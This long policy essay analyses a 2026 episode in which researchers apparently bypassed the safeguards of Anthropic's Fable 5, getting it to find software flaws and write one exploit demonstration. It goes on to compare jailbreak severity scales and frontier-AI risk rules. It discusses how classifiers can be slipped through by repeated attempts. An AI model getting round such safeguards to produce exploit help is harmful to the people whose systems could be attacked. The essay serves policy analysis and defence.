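### The shutdown and the return

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Press reports conflict on whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

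Accounts of what happened that Friday also conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that someone called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

In an order that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or giving any foreign national access to it, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Officials seem to have wanted this result. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario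 Amodei, told him the order meant the model could not remain available.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes both uses as novel. The department had previously held that remote access to software was not an export, and it had never used the military-intelligence power to require a licence for every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

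Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place until 30 June, when he lifted all the remaining controls. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

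Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet the department cleared it first, for users it had approved. This suggests that officials worried most about letting the whole public try to get past Fable 5's safeguards. It also supports thezvi's complaint that there was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders.

### The government's concern

The Commerce Department did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out at the time. The department's case has to be reconstructed from leaked letters and officials' remarks, but it is stronger than many of its critics acknowledged.

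David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the central argument that Amazon's researchers had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking ability of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). If they had, it hardly matters that they used that ability for something minor, since someone else might use it to do serious harm. Anthropic could not easily call the ability ordinary, because it had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April on account of it, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) still describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

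This argument also explains why officials left other companies' models alone. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider them national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is less alarming because the model is less capable at hacking. The ExploitBench results support this distinction.

The distinction also partly answers Anthropic's warning that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new frontier models, because a rule that applies only at Mythos's level would affect far fewer. But every leading developer will reach that level eventually, and none can promise perfect safeguards either. Like Anthropic, Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, doubts that useful frontier models can exist under a rule that demands perfect safeguards.

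Lutnick told Anthropic that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This makes the concern more serious, because a state's specialists can try thousands of variations on a bypass and do by hand whatever the model still refuses to do. They could get more out of a partial bypass than a criminal group could, although a state with good tools of its own would need it less. Mayer Brown has legal doubts but writes that the public record gives the finding of risk a factual basis.

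Officials also wanted time, and one told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. A short delay can help if defenders use it to make lasting repairs, but this one also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders in Project Glasswing.

A further reason for the export limits is much less certain. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. thezvi cites later reporting by The Verge that the suspicion came from confusion with a brief incident some weeks earlier.

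On 12 June nobody outside the companies could say how far the bypass went, and a pause is easy to reverse. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Even thezvi, who thinks there was no real jailbreak, believes Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued, though more for political reasons than technical ones.

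The case lacks evidence that the bypass gave access to anything only Mythos could do. Four Members of Congress (2026) asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the ability was unique to one model, whether models still in public use had it too, and whether the department had tested them all by the same standard. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick as basing the withdrawal on an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Diversion risk concerns who might get hold of a model, so an official can find that risk high without asking what the same people could get elsewhere.

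### Comparing what the bypass produced

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Many less capable models found the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it: those three, GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

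The test's main strength is the range of models on that list. If a model as small and cheap as Haiku can write the demonstration, almost any attacker in 2026 could already get one. An American export order to Anthropic also doesn't restrict Kimi. Fable 5 may have been the least convenient source, because Anthropic found that other public models would identify the flaws without a bypass.

Anthropic did not report how many attempts each model had in the test, how much code it searched or how many false alarms it raised. Such differences largely explain why AISLE and Semgrep disagreed about Mythos Preview's findings in FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Some of the flaws were also already public, so the models may have remembered them, as they might remember Log4Shell. The test probably still undermines the claim that the output in Amazon's report was dangerous, but these problems limit what anyone can infer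 from it about harder flaws.

The closest thing to an independent check is a review by Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic gave her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. The researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws that no model could have seen in training. Turning the models' answers into working scripts took several manual steps.

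Moussouris concluded that the models had done ordinary defensive work. Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models* quotes her as saying that other models can find the bugs used in the paper. Her account agrees with Anthropic's on the main point, but she reviewed the paper and did not repeat the experiments. She has also called the method a guardrail bypass in one place and denied in another that the behaviour amounted to one.

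The open letter that Moussouris and many other security professionals signed received more attention but is weaker evidence. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the signatories named GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi 2.7 as able to do the same work. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper. They were relying on their general experience with the models, which is valuable but doesn't test this case.

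The letter also went further than Anthropic did. According to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, the signatories argued that the government had justified its order by claiming a unique "uplift" from Fable 5, and that even Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons. The second claim is hard to reconcile with ExploitBench. The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that only the two Mythos models could turn a demonstration like the one in Amazon's report into a fully autonomous attack. The signatories' argument would have been stronger if they had said only that Fable 5, with its safeguards, had shown nothing unusual.

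### What else the bypass might reach

Two quantities are in dispute. The first is the uplift from the output that Amazon's researchers obtained. The second is the uplift from everything an attacker could obtain with the same bypass. If S stands for the output they showed and B for everything the bypass can reach, the two quantities are

V(A + S) − V(A)

and

V(A + B) − V(A)

S is part of B, so the second quantity is at least as large as the first, which is about zero according to Anthropic's comparison. The second could be anywhere from about zero to the full uplift from Mythos 5 without safeguards, which was six points in the hospital example.

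A finding of routine output is some evidence that the bypass was harmless, but less than it seems. Suppose an assessor starts by thinking a narrow bypass and a wide one equally likely. A narrow one would certainly have produced routine output. A wide one would probably have done so too, say 80% of the time, because the researchers tried it on flaws they already knew about. The chance that the bypass was wide is then

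(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%

So the evidence lowers it only from 50% to 44%. Tests on easy material can show that a bypass works, but they give little evidence of what it can do on hard material.

thezvi describes the same argument with a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The worrying part is that the bear was out. He rejects the argument in this case because he thinks the safeguards worked as intended, and he proposes an experiment that could prove him wrong. Testers would take real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without knowing where the flaw was, some people would attack the software using Fable 5 and the bypass, and others using the two weaker models.

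This is a good design, but it would be better with a group using Mythos 5 itself, to check that the flaws can be found under the test's conditions. The test would also need many flaws. If nobody using the bypass succeeded on any of 30, the true success rate would probably be below 10%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. Anthropic's account of the case describes no such test, although the company was well placed to run one because it had a large stock of unpublished flaws from Mythos Preview.

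Anthropic responds that the bypass was narrow. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. If that is right, a classifier would still have been working against requests to build a chain of exploits. Other safeguards also remained, including the model's training to refuse harmful requests and a 30-day record of conversations that Anthropic can check for misuse.

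Stamos gave this some support. He told Axios that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. He added that Amazon did not claim otherwise.

But "narrow" describes how many kinds of task a bypass opens, and the government could also be worried about how difficult those tasks are. A bypass that only helped people find flaws would be narrow, but it would still be valuable to an attacker if no other model could find those flaws. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its rules for the classifiers, but nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it, so a request that will turn up an easy flaw can look just like one that will turn up a hard one.

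The single exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic, which later published a list of uses in which it classes exploit development as high-risk, well outside the safety margin. The demonstration belongs in the margin only if it counts as a defensive test, which is roughly how Moussouris sees it.

Mythos Preview clearly led public models only in writing exploits, not in finding flaws, which helps Anthropic's case. If the bypass mostly let users search for flaws, even a deep version of it might have added little to what attackers could already do. The lead in writing exploits was large, but the only public example is one that Haiku could reproduce. A large hidden uplift therefore seems unlikely, but Anthropic's account contains no measurement of it, and the officials quoted in the press cited none.

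Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, tested Fable 5's original safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their view of the original safeguards is striking, since the department had shut the model down over a failure in them. But this doesn't settle the matter, because the assessment comes to the public through Anthropic, without test results, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole, which can be strong and still have one serious weakness.

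Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) says CAISI verified that figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought them strong. With a failure rate of up to 1%, an attacker who made 100 attempts could have as much as a 63% chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts were independent. Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The blocked attempts would also give the company many chances to detect the attacker.

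The new classifier blocks one technique, so it lowers the second quantity only if attackers cannot easily find a variation that works. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. The timeline in *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users soon complained of tighter limits on coding tasks. If Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, it accepted these drawbacks for very little extra security.

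### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had been developing with partners in Project Glasswing. An assessor using CJS scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | How the scoring works |
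|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Highest for expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Higher when the model does more of the work |
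| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Highest if it is already public |

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

In the draft, capability gain means marginal uplift. If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Without this rule, a famous jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could score points on the other three axes and appear serious.

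On Anthropic's findings, the bypass in Amazon's report would be rated CJS-0. The government's objection applies to that rating too. The axis measures what a successful jailbreak gives an attacker, and if assessors look only at the output they have already been shown, they will record a zero before anyone has investigated what else the jailbreak makes possible. A reliable zero requires actively searching for the most harmful output the jailbreak can produce.

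A second rule might help. Assessors may use their judgement to raise the calculated level, but never to lower it. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous enough on its own, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that is worse when combined with others. The draft does not make clear whether assessors can also raise a level after a zero has stopped the scoring. If they can't, the rule would not help in the kind of case that prompted the scale.

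The rule stops a company from revising an embarrassing result downward after the calculation, but it doesn't limit how the company chooses the four scores. It will also leave some ratings too high, which could lead a developer to block more harmless requests, as Anthropic did with its new classifier.

Adding the scores can also misrank jailbreaks for a particular attacker. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that helps novices slightly (1), works on one vulnerability (0), needs no skill (4) and is widely available online (4) totals 9. One that gives experts a severe new capability (4) for many kinds of attack (4), but takes great skill to use (0) and months of specialist work to discover (0), totals 8. A hostile state would much prefer the second, and it has the specialists to discover and use it. An assessor who noticed the problem could correct the ranking by raising the second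 score, but separate ratings for novices and states would address it more directly.

*Resilient Cyber* argues that the scale could mislead in the same way as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 rating of software flaws on which Anthropic based it. Organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to repair first, although the basic score does not show whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or can reach the affected machine. Context also matters for jailbreaks, since the same technique is far more dangerous on a model that controls a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot. *Resilient Cyber* also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer an organisation such as OWASP to run the scale. OWASP, which works on software security, is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities,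 and the author is a founding member of that project.

CNAS had published a rival scheme on 26 June, whose four axes are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" covers how dangerous the released content is, including whether it was already available, so it largely overlaps with capability gain. "Depth", which has no direct counterpart in CJS, records whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended autonomous work. This is useful because Mythos's most worrying ability is to carry out many steps of an attack by itself. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to assess each reported jailbreak by reproducing it, trying variations on it and testing it on other companies' models. The tests on other models would measure the first quantity, and the variations would begin to measure the second.

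In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the idea further by proposing its own rating system in the style of CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easily an attacker can deploy it.

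## How rules use the comparison, and whether they should

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 without any published rule on whether to consider other models' abilities. Companies and governments have written rules for deciding when a model needs stronger protection, but these rules differ widely in how they treat other models. Some thresholds depend only on what a model can do, while others depend on what it adds to a baseline, which ranges from the tools of 2021 to every rival model now available.

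Whether a rule uses an ability threshold or marginal uplift can determine the result. For example, a model equal to Kimi K3.1 Pro could cross an ability threshold and still provide no marginal uplift.

### Company policies

OpenAI uses both kinds of threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires stronger safeguards for models that reach its High or Critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The classification does not depend on whether Mythos 5 can do the same.

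In biology, OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model adds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the baseline for the help a novice gets: "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". That was before ChatGPT, so a new model's help counts as added even though older chatbots already give similar help.

Under the framework, OpenAI also "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

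The condition about overall risk is a marginal test, so it offers little protection in the situation the clause is meant for. If a rival's unguarded model already gives attackers everything OpenAI's model could, loosening OpenAI's safeguards adds almost no risk. The main protection is OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, but they could still fall far below the original standard. The clause may also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

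Anthropic has gone further towards the comparison. Its earlier policy defined the safeguards needed at each level of capability, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

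The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also sets conditions for what it calls marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that Anthropic's own systems add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic judges that systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it has to publish:

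- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of risk
- any benefits of continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body with a say in who sits on the board) must all approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes this kind of candour as the key aim of the company's new risk reports.

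These conditions are better than a bare statement that rivals are just as dangerous, because readers can see both numbers and dispute either. But Anthropic decides whether industry-wide risk is high and whether the comparison played a major role. A company that answered no to both would avoid the extra steps.

The Google DeepMind and Meta policies that METR compared in December 2025 use almost opposite baselines. Google DeepMind's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons measures additional expected harm against a "baseline without generative AI", so a rival's release cannot lower that figure. Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this means that as soon as another model can do the same, the first model stops being critical and Meta's commitment to stop development if it cannot reduce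 the risk no longer applies.

| Threshold or rule | What decides the result | Do rival models count as alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | What the model can do | No |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Help beyond the tools of 2021 | Only those that existed in 2021 |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model can replace scarce experts | Only the best models of 2023, in Anthropic's example |
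| Google DeepMind, weapons, level 1 | Harm beyond a world without generative AI | No |
| Meta, critical risk | What the model uniquely enables | Apparently yes |
| Microsoft, weapons, Low | Whether answers go beyond public information | Not specified |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability on a classified benchmark | Not mentioned |

### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, such as materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The law excludes risk from information a model gives if much the same information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model.

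Those last words make this exception much narrower than Meta's "uniquely". A developer can point to a textbook or a website but not to a competitor's chatbot, so it cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that another model gives the same one. The exception also covers only information, so it does not apply to a model that carries out a network attack by itself. It may become hard to apply because people post chatbots' answers online, which makes it harder to tell whether a page is an independent source.

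SB 53 also gives the companies' own wording legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. This rewards vague promises, and a company can defend itself with a clause that lets it relax its safeguards when rivals do. The company also chooses which document the law applies to. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, and OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI might therefore be able to break a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without breaking the law.

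The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, its developer can skip some of the work, including independent external evaluation.

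A dangerous rival model makes a new model easier to justify under a marginal standard, but not under the Code, which requires the reference model's risks to be acceptable. The developer must also know a good deal about the reference model's design and safeguards, which in practice favours comparing a new model with the developer's own earlier models.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the main federal rule, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

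Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence.

The order's text mentions no comparison with other models, so a covered model could be the only one of its kind or one of a dozen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that gaps could appear if major developers declined to take part or if officials drew the criteria too narrowly. The benchmark's contents are secret, so it could still include a comparison. A fixed threshold would cover more models every few months.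 If the director keeps raising it as models improve, the threshold becomes relative to other models in practice.

The harm from the 30-day delay also depends on rivals. If an open-weight model is going to catch up on a certain date anyway, delaying a closed model by a month gives hospitals and software makers a month less to use it for repairs before then. If the closed model's lead is four months, they lose a quarter of that time. To justify the delay, government testers would need to find something in that month worth more than the repairs.

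Officials met the deadline of 1 August but did not publish the framework. Constantin, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered. Most of what the public knows comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

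*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes a relative test. It reports that the White House framework covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cybersecurity and hacking capabilities, as measured by benchmarks. Companies and the White House might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not those from Meta or SpaceX.

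If two equally strong models led the field, both would need review under a test for the state of the art, whereas a test for marginal uplift could exempt each because of the other. But the state of the art advances, so a model that needed review in August might not need it in December, even though it would be just as capable of breaking into a hospital's computers.

The framework exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Chinese developers publish the strongest open models for hacking, and an American review cannot stop them. An American open model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro adds little for attackers who can run Kimi, so reviewing it would mostly delay its legitimate users.

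That defence fails if an American company publishes an open model that hacks better than any other. Its marginal uplift could be large, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that exempt open models might face review later if their capabilities make a breakthrough. That might address the problem, but it matters whether the review would happen before the weights are released, and no public document specifies this.

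Secrecy also makes the comparison hard for outsiders to contest. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. A small company cannot argue that its model adds nothing to existing ones if it does not know which models the government uses for comparison. Although the scheme is voluntary, executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, and Conner calls the scheme a de facto licensing system.

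### Ten small increases

A standard that compares each new model with current alternatives can let risk build up, even when everybody applies it honestly. Suppose the chance of a serious attack in a given year is 2%, and a regulator blocks any model that adds more than two percentage points. If ten models then come out one after another and each adds one point, all ten pass and the chance rises to 12%.

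| Release (illustrative figures) | Risk before | Risk after | Added by this model | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3 | 4% | 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 10 | 11% | 12% | 1 point | 10 points |

The regulator blocks none of the models, and the risk rises from 2% to 12%. NTIA's test for open weights has this weakness because it counts only the risk beyond that of models already published. A developer could also exploit it by releasing a model in stages. The regulator would block a model that added five points at once, but not three versions that added two, two and one.

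The total doesn't prove that any single decision was wrong. If each model brought benefits worth more than one point of risk, releasing all ten could be sensible. But the two-point limit doesn't weigh benefits, and those depend on the baseline just as the risks do. The ninth model already did most of what the tenth does for a hospital's security team. A regulator who measures the risk against the ninth model but the benefits against a world without AI will approve almost anything.

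*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises the same worry about company policies. It found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could collectively weaken standards over time. In the example above, that happens even though the limit stays at two points throughout.

### Two equal models

The drift in the table takes ten releases. Two are enough if the models are equally good. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with existing tools, and a 5% chance with model M, with model N, or with both. M's marginal uplift when N is available is

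V(A + N + M) − V(A + N) = 5% − 5% = 0

and N's is zero for the same reason. Yet the two together add

V(A + M + N) − V(A) = 5% − 2% = 3 points

Under the two-point limit, the result depends on the order of release. If M comes first, it adds three points and the regulator blocks it. But if the regulator has no authority over N's developer and N is released first, M adds nothing and passes. If both developers apply in the same week and each treats the other's model as certain to be released, both models pass, although blocking both would have kept the chance at 2%.

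Safeguards raise the same difficulty. Say the three points represent $60 million of expected harm a year, and good safeguards would cost each developer $10 million in lost business. Guarding both models would prevent that harm for $20 million, assuming the safeguards hold, but guarding only one would cost $10 million and prevent nothing, because the attacker would use the other. If each developer looks only at its own marginal effect, both will leave their models unguarded.

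Under OpenAI's clause on rivals, two guarded models could end up like this. Suppose M's developer drops its safeguards first, which adds three percentage points to the risk. N's developer then loosens its own, adding nothing further. If M's developer later restores its safeguards, the risk stays at 5%, so neither company can undo the damage alone. The usual calculation holds everybody else's behaviour fixed, so it leaves out part of the harm from releasing an unguarded model, which is that competitors gain a reason to do the same. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival would limit the damage by an amount that depends on how lax the rival is.

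### The case for counting alternatives

People who want rules to take alternatives into account can accept all of this arithmetic, but they point out that an official often has power over only one model. If N is an open-weight model from another country, restricting M leaves the attacker's chance at 5% and takes the service away from M's legitimate users, including hospitals that use it to repair their software.

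Such a restriction could even increase harm. Suppose 100 criminal groups are planning attacks. Forty use M, and its developer detects and cuts off 20 of them, who then give up. The other 60 use N on their own machines. If each of the 80 remaining groups has a 5% chance of success, four succeed on average. If the government removes M, all 100 groups use N and five succeed on average. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because the groups most afraid of detection would have avoided M anyway, and some of those that M's developer caught would have switched to N instead of giving up. But regulators cannot take any of this into account under a rule that ignores N.

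A rule of this kind also does the most harm to developers whose models get tested. After researchers found a bypass in Fable 5, Anthropic lost the product for more than two weeks over output that Anthropic says every other model it tried could reproduce. A company that sees this has less reason to let outsiders examine its models or to report what they find. The effect is stronger under a voluntary scheme, because a developer that doesn't take part may avoid the finding altogether.

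Anthropic's reason for changing its policy extends the argument over time. A careful developer that pauses alone may fall behind and so lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and influence the rules. This is plausible, but a company that wanted to keep selling its models would argue the same thing. The argument depends on rivals continuing development without adequate protections, so outsiders should read the policy's required comparison with competitors most closely.

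The defenders are right about a decision that affects one model, but wrong if they use the same figure to design a rule for a whole industry. The baseline A should contain whatever the decision cannot change. The developer of M should therefore include N, while a government that can set conditions on both M and N should exclude both, which makes three points the relevant figure. Specifying whose decision is being discussed resolves much of the disagreement.

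### Remedies and objections

One way to stop the drift is to fix the baseline at a past date, as OpenAI does with 2021. In the example with ten releases, a regulator who measured from the original baseline would block the third model, because the total would by then be three points. A fixed date also prevents the availability of one model from being used to excuse another that is equally capable, provided that both came out after that date.

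A fixed baseline gets less realistic every year. A weak new model could cross the threshold by offering help that attackers can now download, and the safeguards it needed would inconvenience its users without keeping that help from attackers. Testing also gets harder, because researchers cannot recreate the internet of 2021 for a trial. There is no obviously correct baseline year, either. Moving the date from 2021 to 2023 means accepting as normal the help that 2023 models gave, which is a political choice about how much risk to tolerate.

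An absolute ceiling avoids the need to choose a year for comparison. A government could require the annual chance of a certain kind of attack to stay below 4%, or ban the general sale of any model with a certain ability. A public ceiling would at least make any later weakening visible, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues. But that study found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Estimates of the risk are also so uncertain that two honest assessors could easily put the same model on different sides of 4%.

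Once N has raised the chance to 5%, blocking M won't bring it back down, so the defenders' argument applies even to a perfectly measured ceiling. Officials then need a second rule for later models, and the obvious candidate is a marginal one.

Shared attribution would divide the total among the models that produce it. The standard method in game theory is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It takes every order in which the models could have arrived, works out what each one adds in each order, and averages the results. If M comes first it adds three points, and if it comes second it adds none, so its share is

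(3 + 0) / 2 = 1.5 points

N's share is also 1.5, so the two shares add up to the full three. In the hospital example, O adds six points if it comes first and one if it comes second, so its share is 3.5. M adds seven if it comes first and two if it comes second, so its share is 4.5. The shares add up to eight, which now includes the five points that either model could supply.

This is a poor way to decide which models to block, though it would be a reasonable way to divide a fee or an insurance premium among developers. M's share of 1.5 points and N's share are both under the two-point limit, so both models would still pass. With ten equal models, each share would be 0.3 points, and a developer could reduce its apparent responsibility by waiting for more competitors. The share also doesn't predict what a restriction would achieve, since removing M alone still prevents nothing. Calculating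 the shares requires an estimate of the attacker's chances for every combination of models. Ten models have 1,024 combinations, and even one comparison between two models can require a trial with thousands of people.

Limits on the whole industry deal with the problem more directly, because they change what both developers do at once. Anthropic recommends that third parties oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide which must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards and smaller developers to be spared unnecessary work. For non-novel chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that a developer have to argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. Overseers would still need a baseline for "more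 likely", and two who chose different baselines could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

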